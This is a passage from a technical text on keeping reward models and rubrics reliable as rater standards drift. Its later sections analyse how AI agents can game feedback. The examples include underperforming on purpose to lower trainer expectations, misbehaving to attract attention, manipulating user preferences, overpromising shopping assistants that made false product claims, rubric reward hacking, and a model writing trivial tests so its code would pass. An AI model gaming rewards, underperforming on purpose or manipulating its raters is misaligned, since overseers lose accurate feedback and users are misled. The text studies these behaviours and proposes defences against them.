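The preference reverses once accuracy has more than 62.5 percent of the weight. If the team pools equal numbers of early and late verdicts, its reward model will learn a probability of 0.54, which is close to a coin toss, even though the rater had a clear preference in both periods.

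### Linking one period to the next

Comparisons have another gap when each period has its own answers. Suppose that in spring, raters compare two answers from the old model, O1 and O2, and prefer O1 73 percent of the time. In autumn they compare two answers from the new model, N1 and N2, and prefer N1 equally often. All of these sets of rewards fit the verdicts perfectly:

| | O1 | O2 | N1 | N2 |
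|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models equally good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New model much better | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| New model much worse | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

More comparisons within each period can't show which row is right. A neural network reward model will still produce some offset between the periods, because it scores old and new answers using shared features such as length and tone. But the comparisons don't test that offset, and it affects policy training. A language model that can write in either style will learn the new style if the reward model's scores match the second row, and avoid it if they match the third.

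Pairing old answers with new ones measures the offset directly. If raters prefer N1 to O1 73 percent of the time, N1 must be worth 2 and N2 1. In principle, one comparison links the two scales, but in practice a good estimate needs many. If raters choose the new model's answer in 140 of 200 mixed pairs, its average lead is about 0.85 points, with a margin of error of 0.3. Both answers in a pair should respond to the same request, and the requests should come from both periods, because the new model may be better only at the kind of request people make now.

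Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of this kind. They offered crowdworkers several versions of the assistant at once, from different rounds and points in training, both to keep the answers varied and to see which version people preferred. To compare separately trained reward models, they added a constant to each model's scores so that all the models had the same average score on a common test set. This makes the scores easier to compare, but only people's judgments can show whether the newer answers are better.

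Raters who judge mixed pairs in autumn use their autumn standard. If they now care more about accuracy than they did in spring, some spring verdicts will contradict the new ones, and no offset can reconcile them. To check for such a change, the team can use some of the spring pairs as anchor items.

### How earlier projects refreshed their data

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They collected comparisons throughout training, though less often as it went on, and kept refitting the reward model. Because refitting changed the agents' reward, they chose learning algorithms that tolerate such changes.

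They also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A changing standard can't explain the failure, because the labels came from a program that always followed the game's true score. The agents had reached situations that the early clips didn't cover.

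The same project's runs with human raters are harder to interpret. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including mistakes, uneven labelling rates and disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues updated the assistant and its reward model roughly every week for about five weeks. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. So in each round, the team collected comparisons of the best current model's answers, added them to the existing data and trained a new reward model on all of it.

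Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also been trained on about 20 percent more data and with better settings. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test with two data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only comparisons from the first stage, and the other had about 15,000 from each of three stages. They trained an assistant on each data set with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

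This rules out the amount of data as the reason, but the later comparisons differed from the early ones in both the answers and the people who judged them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their group of crowdworkers changed and probably improved during the project. They also found smaller differences between some of their models than in an earlier experiment. They attribute this mainly to a different way of generating answers, but add that the crowdworkers or their expectations may have changed, since most had by then been talking to better models. If the later crowdworkers had also judged the first-stage answers, the team could have estimated how much of the gain came from the new answers.

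The final reward model correctly predicted 74 percent of raters' verdicts on the earliest answers but 67 percent on the newest. Bai and colleagues conclude that good answers are harder to tell apart, but less consistent raters would have produced the same drop.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger effort, in which Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs that raters considered almost equal rose sharply, and Meta attributed this to better models producing two good answers. That is plausible, but over the same period Meta also added raters, the existing raters gained practice, and the conversations got longer. Repeating the same anchor items in every batch would have shown whether raters had become less willing to call one answer better.

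### Fewer new human judgements

Two open recipes for training language models, from 2025 and 2026, rely heavily on automated judges. One of them, *Olmo 3* (2025), first tried to update its older preference data by having better models write the answers, but this brought no improvement. The gains came from pairs whose two answers differed clearly in quality. A GPT model judged some of these pairs, and others came from delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. Updating preference data with newer answers is therefore not useful if the two answers in each pair are too close in quality.

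*Rufus-Air* (2026) used no new human labels. At every step, its language model generated new answers and learned from the scores an existing open reward model gave them, so the answers were judged by the standard already built into that reward model. The prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, but the language model did not train on that dataset's old answers or preference labels.

A team can also write its standard as a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks for each answer. This prevents some kinds of drift. If accuracy has 80 percent of the weight, it keeps that weight until someone edits the rubric, and the team can record the date of the edit. Using the same version of the language model with the same instructions also prevents the grading from becoming stricter or more lenient between batches.

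### When a fixed rubric stops teaching

A fixed rubric can become less useful during training. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), a rubric may be so strict at the start that every answer gets a low score, and so easy later that most answers meet all the criteria. In either case, the scores do little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Many training methods calculate an answer's advantage by comparing its score with the average for a group of answers to the same request. If all eight answers in a group score 10 out of 10, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

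One remedy is to write harder criteria as the model improves. *RARE* (2026) tested this on video scripts by training two copies of a partly trained model further, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. The copy with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. The copies started out identical, so initial quality can't explain the difference, although 20 steps is a short test.

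Other systems train the program that writes the criteria. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the program for writing criteria that are linked to correct final answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) saves cases where the criteria failed to separate different answers and trains the program on them.

These revisions deliberately reintroduce a moving standard, as in shaping. Suppose a model meets nine of a rubric's ten criteria. The team replaces five that it always meets with five harder ones, of which it meets two. Its score falls from 9 to 6, even though its answers are no worse. To avoid misreading such a drop, the team can score the same batch of answers with both versions of the rubric.

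Revising a rubric can also change what it rewards, especially if the old criteria were incomplete. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a deliberately crude example in which a model must write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique for looking up documents before answering. The starting rubric required only that the survey mention the first paper to propose the technique, so an answer could name that paper, get everything else wrong and still earn full marks.

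### What freezing the grader leaves open

A frozen grader can still be inaccurate. *RLVP* (2026) tested a language model that judged its own work on tasks where all its attempts were failing. The model learned from a simple fixed rule in every run but learned nothing from its own judgements. The researchers then froze the judge to see whether its changing standard was the cause. The frozen judge failed in the same way, and they traced the problem to false alarms, which occurred about 6 percent of the time.

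A frozen reward model can also reverse its preference when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The researchers then added text warning that the correct answer might be harmful or misleading, and text calling the wrong answer helpful and safe. The reward model switched to the wrong date. The researchers searched for inputs that cause such reversals, so the example doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. But if a new language model reassures users more often, a frozen reward model may score it higher even though people's standards haven't changed.

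Upgrading the grader can change the scores too. *LLM Judges as Raters* found large differences in severity between models, but *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that switching between judges of 12 to 27 billion parameters changed the performance of its criteria-based preference model by at most a few hundredths. The two findings may be compatible, because a harsher judge can still rank responses in the same order. A team that uses only the ranking may therefore be able to change graders safely, but a team that requires a minimum score, such as 7, has to reset that threshold.

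The most serious problem is that a model can satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this in medicine and science. When the grader was weak, training raised the grader's scores, but scores from a panel of stronger models did not show the same improvement. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Answers became more complete, but factual correctness, concision, relevance and overall quality fell when judged without the rubric. Because the panel also consisted of language models, it may miss some of the same errors as the graders, although the researchers had calibrated it against experts.

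This failure is easy to mistake for drift. If rubric scores rise while people approve fewer answers, a team that trusts its rubric may conclude that its raters have become too strict. Anchor items would help show whether the raters' standards have changed.

Human judgements can keep a rubric from straying too far. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternately trains a rubric writer and a grader so that their scores reproduce people's choices between pairs of answers. The age of the human data matters here too, because a rubric that reproduces comparisons from 2023 also reproduces that year's standards. Individual criteria can also become outdated, for example when a rubric for tax advice contains last year's allowance.

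### Asking again after the consequences

People can also misjudge an answer because they haven't used it yet. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes longitudinal alignment, in which users rate an answer immediately and again after they have had a chance to act on it. The researchers built BITE, a browser extension that recognises conversations on nine topics, such as shopping, travel and homework, and asks for a first rating after the conversation. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the original answer and asks for a second rating.

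Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. Many second ratings were lower:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |

Ratings of harmfulness changed 15 times, always towards more harm (p = 0.083).

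The p-values look surprisingly high for such one-sided changes. If the 29 drops in clarity were independent, they would almost never occur by chance. The tests probably compared the eight people's averages, which is more cautious because one critical person can account for many of the drops. Five qualities were tested, so even the evidence of a change in trust (p = 0.045) is weak.

Some changes in ratings are easier to understand from the interviews than from the numbers. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. This new information could change the participant's rating without any change in their standard of accuracy. Such a correction is more useful to a reward model than the first rating, and a frozen grader with the same outdated knowledge would not have made it.

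Other drops in ratings may be unrelated to consequences. One participant said that the repeated questions had drawn attention to the model's habit of agreeing too readily. Participants also rated single answers, so becoming stricter overall would lower their ratings, whereas in a comparison between answers it would cancel out. The study had no group that gave second ratings after the same delay without a related event. Adding one would help separate the effect of consequences from the effects of time and repeated questioning.

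A team that collects delayed ratings should keep the first ratings and store the delayed ones beside them. Answers that lead to an email are an unusual sample, and homework made up 69 percent of the conversations BITE captured, so a reward model trained only on conversations with second ratings would learn mainly about those uses. BITE only collects ratings and doesn't retrain any model, so the study can't show whether delayed ratings would produce a better assistant.

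### A worked refresh

In this constructed example, a team has 20,000 comparisons from last year and a new language model. It can afford 3,000 more human judgements. The original raters are still available, and the team spreads the work over three weeks:

| Days | Work | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Judge a random sample of old pairs again | 500 |
| 1–3 | Judge mixed pairs of old and new answers | 400 |
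| 7–8 | Repeat some of the old pairs from days 1–3 | 300 |
| 9 | Decide which old verdicts to keep | – |
| 10–14 | Relabel old pairs of the kind that changed | 1,000 |
| 10–14 | Judge pairs of new answers | 800 |
| 15–21 | Train the reward model and check it | – |

Before the first day, the team saves the current guideline, rubric, grader and reward model so it can tell later which of them changed. It shuffles the old pairs together with the mixed pairs and hides which model wrote each answer.

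On day 9, it compares verdicts that raters have reversed since last year with those they reversed within a few days. A language model has sorted the pairs into those where one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer, and all the rest:

| Kind of pair | Reversed since last year | Reversed within days |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against warmth | 46 of 120 (38%) | 14 of 72 (19%) |
| All others | 64 of 380 (17%) | 31 of 228 (14%) |

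For the other pairs, the two rates are close enough that ordinary inconsistency could explain the reversals, so the team keeps the old verdicts on about 15,200 comparisons. Verdicts on pairs that set accuracy against warmth reversed twice as often as inconsistency would predict, and most of those reversals favoured the more accurate answer. After asking rested raters for their reasons, the team concludes that the raters' preferences have really changed.

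About 4,800 of the 20,000 comparisons are of this kind, too many to relabel. The team relabels a random 1,000 of them and excludes the old verdicts on the rest from training. It keeps the answers so that raters can judge them in a later refresh. If any of these pairs involve dangerous requests, the team relabels them first.

Raters prefer the new model's answer in 260 of the 400 mixed pairs, or 65 percent, whereas the old reward model predicted 75 percent. The gap is about four standard errors, so the old reward model overrates the new answers and shouldn't guide further training. The team trains the new reward model on half of the mixed pairs and saves the other half for testing, along with a fifth of the relabelled and new pairs.

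Before using the new reward model, the team checks several things:

- **Accuracy by group.** It tests kept, relabelled and new pairs separately. Raters reversed 14 percent of ordinary verdicts within days, so even a perfect reward model could match at most about 92 percent of them.
- **The link between models.** On the 200 saved mixed pairs, the predicted share of wins for the new model should be close to the raters' share, which has a margin of error of about 7 points.
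- **Wording.** The team paraphrases both answers in a sample of pairs and counts how often the reward model changes its preference.
- **The automated grader.** If the team has upgraded it, both versions score the same answers, and the team resets any threshold that depends on the old scores.

The last check is a short training run. The team trains one copy of the language model with the old reward model and another with the new one. Raters compare the copies' answers without seeing a rubric or knowing which copy wrote which, and someone checks the answers for accuracy and length. If the copy trained with the new reward model wins without becoming less accurate or more long-winded, the team can start the full run.

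After release, the team asks a sample of users to rate answers again once they have acted on them. It also asks a second sample to rate answers again after the same delay, regardless of whether anything has happened. The team keeps the old reward model in case it needs to revert, and saves examples of any new behaviour for the next refresh.

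## When the agent's behaviour changes the trainer's standards

When a trainer judges an agent against what it usually does, the agent's past behaviour helps set the standard for its next score. An agent trained to collect as much praise as possible may then get more by lowering the trainer's expectations than by doing better work. This can happen without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises total reward, even if it does so by changing the trainer's standards.

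### What a slump earns

A constructed example shows when a slump pays. The trainer expects a result of b, the agent produces a result of r, and the feedback is the difference, r − b. The trainer then moves the expectation part of the way towards the result:

change in b = k(r − b)

If k is 0.1 and the trainer expects 10, a result of 0 earns −10 and lowers the expectation to 9. Every change in b is k times the feedback, so adding up all the moves gives:

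total feedback = (final b − initial b) / k

The total feedback depends only on the trainer's first and last expectations. If the agent's results fall from 10 to 0 and stay there until the trainer expects 0, the agent receives 10 / 0.1 = 100 points of blame. If its results then return to 10 and stay there until the trainer expects 10 again, it receives 100 points of praise, and the total is zero. Steady excellence and steady failure both receive zero feedback per move once the trainer expects them.

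Discounting later feedback by a factor γ per move restores the right incentive, because the total then rises with the agent's discounted results:

discounted feedback = ((1 − γ) × discounted results − initial b) / (1 − γ + γk)

The incentive is weak, though. With γ = 0.99, improving the result by one point adds only 0.09 points of feedback, compared with a full point from a trainer whose standard is fixed.

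If blame counts half as much as praise, a slump becomes profitable. The fall costs 50 points and the recovery earns 100, so the agent gains 50 and can do it again. Shorter slumps pay more per move:

| Behaviour, repeated indefinitely | Average result | Feedback per move, equal weights | Feedback per move, blame halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 moves at 0, then 50 at 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.49 |
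| 10 moves at 0, then 10 at 10 | 5 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 0 and 10 in turn | 5 | 0 | 1.32 |

The agent that receives the most reward alternates between success and failure. Its trainer comes to expect about 5, so each success gets about 5 points of praise and each failure about 5 points of blame. The blame counts as only 2.6 points, so the agent gains about 2.4 points every two moves. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't remove this gain.

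The example assumes that the trainer scores every move, sees the results accurately, adjusts at a constant rate and has no standard apart from the expectation. Real trainers probably do have a separate standard. Ho's trainers were still praising the virtual dog's correct steps after it had been perfect for seven days, so steady good work earns more reward than it does in the example.

The weight of blame matters just as much. In both of their 2012 experiments with Tetris, Knox and colleagues found that trainers in every group gave more praise than blame per move (p < 0.025), as Thomaz had observed earlier. This fits the example but doesn't establish its assumption, because a trainer who weights praise and blame equally will also give more praise while an agent improves. Testing the assumption requires comparing how people respond to good and bad surprises of the same size. MacGlashan's dog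 experiment gave only a tentative sign that people reward improvement more than they punish decline. Prospect theory suggests the opposite, because it holds that losses feel larger than equal gains. If blame counted double, the agent would lose 100 points on the round trip.

### Agents that played worse when feedback waned

An agent can also influence how often its trainer responds. In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether people would give more feedback if the agent misbehaved whenever their attention dropped. They assigned 79 people to train TAMER agents in one of three groups:

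- **Greedy (19 people).** The agent always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback.
- **Reactive (30 people).** The agent chose at random among five placements, ranging from the best predicted to the worst. The less often the trainer had recently responded, the likelier the bad placements became.
- **Yoked (30 people).** The agent misbehaved in the same way, but its misbehaviour followed the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive group.

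The yoked group separates the effect of misbehaving in response to the trainer from the effect of misbehaving at all. The reactive agents responded quickly because feedback on the latest move made up about 80 percent of their measure of recent feedback.

The researchers expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and train the best agents. But across all the trainers they analysed, the groups' feedback rates did not differ significantly, and the greedy agents learned to play better than the reactive ones (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). The deliberate bad moves can't directly explain this difference in play, because the researchers tested every agent with learning switched off and had it take the action it predicted was best.

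They then looked only at successful trainers, whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines a game, because a bad move stands out only if the agent can also make good ones. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. The reactive group now gave feedback somewhat more often than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

Even that result may be partly due to excluding the unsuccessful trainers. Someone who rarely responds to a misbehaving agent will probably train it badly, so the exclusion may have removed the people on whom the method failed. A marginal difference in a subgroup chosen by outcome is too weak to support Knox and colleagues' claim that they established the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention.

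The researchers suggest two reasons why the misbehaving agents learned less. First, feedback on bad moves teaches an agent which poor placements are worse, but playing Tetris well requires telling the best few placements apart. Second, frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose replacing the trainers' scores with scores from a fixed rule and training the agents again on the same moves. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be their choice of moves.

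The experiment measured how often people responded, not what they expected, so it doesn't test whether a drop in the agent's performance makes later feedback more positive. The agents also misbehaved by following a programmed rule rather than discovering the misbehaviour. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a modern language model.

### Displays that keep trainers engaged

An agent can hold a trainer's attention without playing badly. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues added a bar graph to the screen on which people trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. The graph showed 16 people how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and showed 19 others how uncertain the agent was about each move. A control group of 16 saw no graph. Participants could train the agent as often as they liked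 for seven days.

The program measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards on which the agent had already received feedback. Any feedback, correct or not, therefore lowered the measured uncertainty.

Both graphs kept people training for longer. The group that saw the agent's performance gave 1.7 times more feedback than the control group, and the group that saw its uncertainty gave 3.9 times more. But the agents' final scores did not follow the amount of feedback:

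| Display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|
| Performance | 1,241.8 |
| None | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 645.1 |

Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so the ranking could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspected that people who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback just to lower the bar on the graph. They simulated this by adding random praise or blame to a quarter of the moves that had received no feedback in the control group's records. The agents trained on the altered records scored about as low as those in the uncertainty group. Such feedback could therefore explain the uncertainty group's low score, but the simulation doesn't show that it did.

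The researchers connect their results to the saying "you get what you measure", which applies to agents as well as people. If an agent earned reward for attracting feedback and could choose its own display, it would learn to show its uncertainty because that display produced the most feedback, even though it also produced the lowest scores.

### Which version of the person should judge?

If an agent can change the standard by which people judge it, its designers have to decide which standard counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model for this choice, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the outside world and θ:

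T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) also depends on θ, so the same person can score the same step differently when their state of mind changes. In the slump example, θ is the expectation b.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown one at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates the next at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, showing him five in a row gives these totals:

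| Standard that judges all five steps | Total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial standard | −500 | Do nothing |
| Bob's standard at each step | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | Show them |
| Bob's final standard | +500 | Show them |

When each step is scored by the standard the person holds at that step, the agent can accept an early loss to change the standard and gain more later. The agent loses 100 points when Bob first objects, but it comes out ahead from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible states of mind and can't undo the change from one to the other. If the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be before it, a sufficiently far-sighted agent will bring the change about.

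Under the final standard, the initial objection doesn't count, so changing Bob is beneficial from the first step. In the slump example, this standard strangely lets the agent raise its total by failing at the end. Over 100 moves, an agent that always scores 10 gets a total of zero from a trainer who expects 10. If it fails on the last 22 moves, the trainer ends up expecting only about 1, and by that standard the whole run is worth about 680 points.

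The initial standard avoids both problems in these examples, but it can lock people into their initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he loses interest. Refitting the reward model may not help, because the influenced Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. The initial standard also doesn't always prevent influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him in that life even though he is unhappy.

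Carroll and colleagues compare common training methods with these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks uses the user's standard at each step. Training for a long time on a reward model fitted once resembles using the initial standard throughout. When raters compare finished answers, they judge by the standard they have after reading them, which could reward flattery or a falsely confident tone. This last comparison is loose, since a paid rater reads an answer for a few minutes and may never use it. The paper also lists TAMER with the methods that add up feedback, each piece judged by the standard at the time, but the 2008 version accounts for only the next piece of feedback, so it fits the paper's short-sighted objective better.

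That objective removes any incentive to invest in changing someone, but other incentives to influence them can remain. For example, clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that optimises only immediate reward will choose it, while one that optimises long-term reward may not. Other objectives use the standards the person would have had without the AI system, or allow only policies that leave those standards unaffected. With either approach, we lose the chance to help people improve their standards.

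The paper's proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the accepted policies, it chooses one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. For Bob, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

All of these examples are small, and the model assumes the designer knows every version of the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with perfect knowledge.

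### Promises and disappointments

An agent that can talk to its trainer can change the trainer's expectations without changing its performance. Suppose the agent in the slump example warns the trainer that a task is very hard, and the trainer lowers the expectation from 10 to 5. If the agent keeps scoring 10, it earns an extra 5 / 0.1 = 50 points while the expectation recovers, and it loses no points to a slump.

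When people rate an answer before they know the outcome, the rating partly measures their hopes, so the agent has an incentive to raise those hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the customers and supplying the feedback. In one version, the larger model rated each conversation immediately. In the other, it was first told a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. The simulation could generate that outcome without using the assistant's claims, so a false promise could not improve it.

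The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants and rate it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements:

| Assistant trained on | Rating before (out of 5) | Rating after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. In the simulations, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while the customers' actual benefit fell, and one assistant claimed that two products had a resolution that neither had.

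Waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings removed much of the reward for overpromising in this study, where each shopper had a stated requirement that a product either met or did not. In a task without such a requirement, people may compare the outcome with what they had been led to expect, and then an agent would get higher ratings by promising less. Liang and colleagues did not test that case. A later rating also reflects the person's standards at that later time, so it has the same weakness as Bob's final standard.

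### Influence that trainers want

A ban on changing people's standards would rule out many useful changes. A trainer who has only seen a robot fold a shirt in two minutes may be satisfied until it does so in twenty seconds. The trainer's standard then rises because they have learned what is possible. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the person may be the main purpose of teaching and therapy systems.

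In *Constructive Alignment*, a direct response to Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this point. They argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They would let an AI system pursue its estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints, including the following. The system should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. The person should still endorse the result afterwards. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

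The remaining constraint is a budget for influence. At each time t, designers estimate how far the person's preferences under the system's policy are from what they would have been under a baseline policy. Each distance must stay below a limit δ, and the sum of the distances must stay below a limit B. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, regardless of how quickly they changed.

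A budget alone doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation. The agent uses the same amount of the budget whether it raises a trainer's expectation from 5 to 10 by showing what it can do or lowers that expectation from 10 to 5 by deliberately performing badly. The constraint on beliefs does distinguish them, because the demonstration makes the trainer's idea of the agent's ability more accurate, while the deliberate poor performance makes it less accurate. This test doesn't settle changes in values, such as Bob's, because there is no fact that would show which version is right.

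The paper is theoretical and doesn't specify how large the budget should be or how to measure preferences well enough to enforce it. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. They concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences result from addiction or discrimination.

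### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to stop crediting an action with the praise that follows later actions. COACH's basic advantage update already works this way, since it does not try to maximise summed feedback. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. In one experiment, a model writes test cases for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases, which made the second step easy. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing the outcome.

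Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this scheme the agent has no incentive to use an action to control later situations or rewards. In the slump example, failing when the trainer expects 10 would lose the agent 10 points, or 5 if blame counts half, and the praise for recovering would no longer offset that loss. The proof doesn't cover influence within a single step, so the agent can still earn reward by flattering the overseer. The agent may also miss good long-term plans whose value the overseer fails to foresee.

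If a team does need to add up feedback over time, it can include a reward on a fixed scale. In the slump example with blame halved, the agent that alternates between 0 and 10 earns 1.32 more points per move than the agent that always scores 10. Adding a bonus of 0.3 points for each point of result gives the steady agent 3 points per move and the erratic one 1.32 + 1.5 = 2.82, so the steady agent gets more reward. The bonus needs a measure of results that doesn't depend on the trainer's expectations, such as lines cleared in Tetris. If there is no such measure, trainers can compare two recorded attempts at the same task side by side, so the same expectation applies to both.

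The team should also control what the trainer learns about the agent. It should make progress graphs from the program's logs and choose samples of the agent's work at random, in a way the agent can't influence. Someone should check the agent's messages about how hard a task is, or how well it went, before the person who scores the task sees them.

Before training, the team can test whether an agent earns more reward by failing on purpose and recovering than by working steadily. It scripts an agent for each strategy, has trainers score both over the same number of moves, and adds up the feedback as the learning algorithm would. If the agent that fails and recovers earns more, a capable learner could find the same strategy. The test should run long enough for the trainers' expectations to settle, and different trainers should score the two agents, because a trainer who has just watched the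 steady one would judge the other against it.
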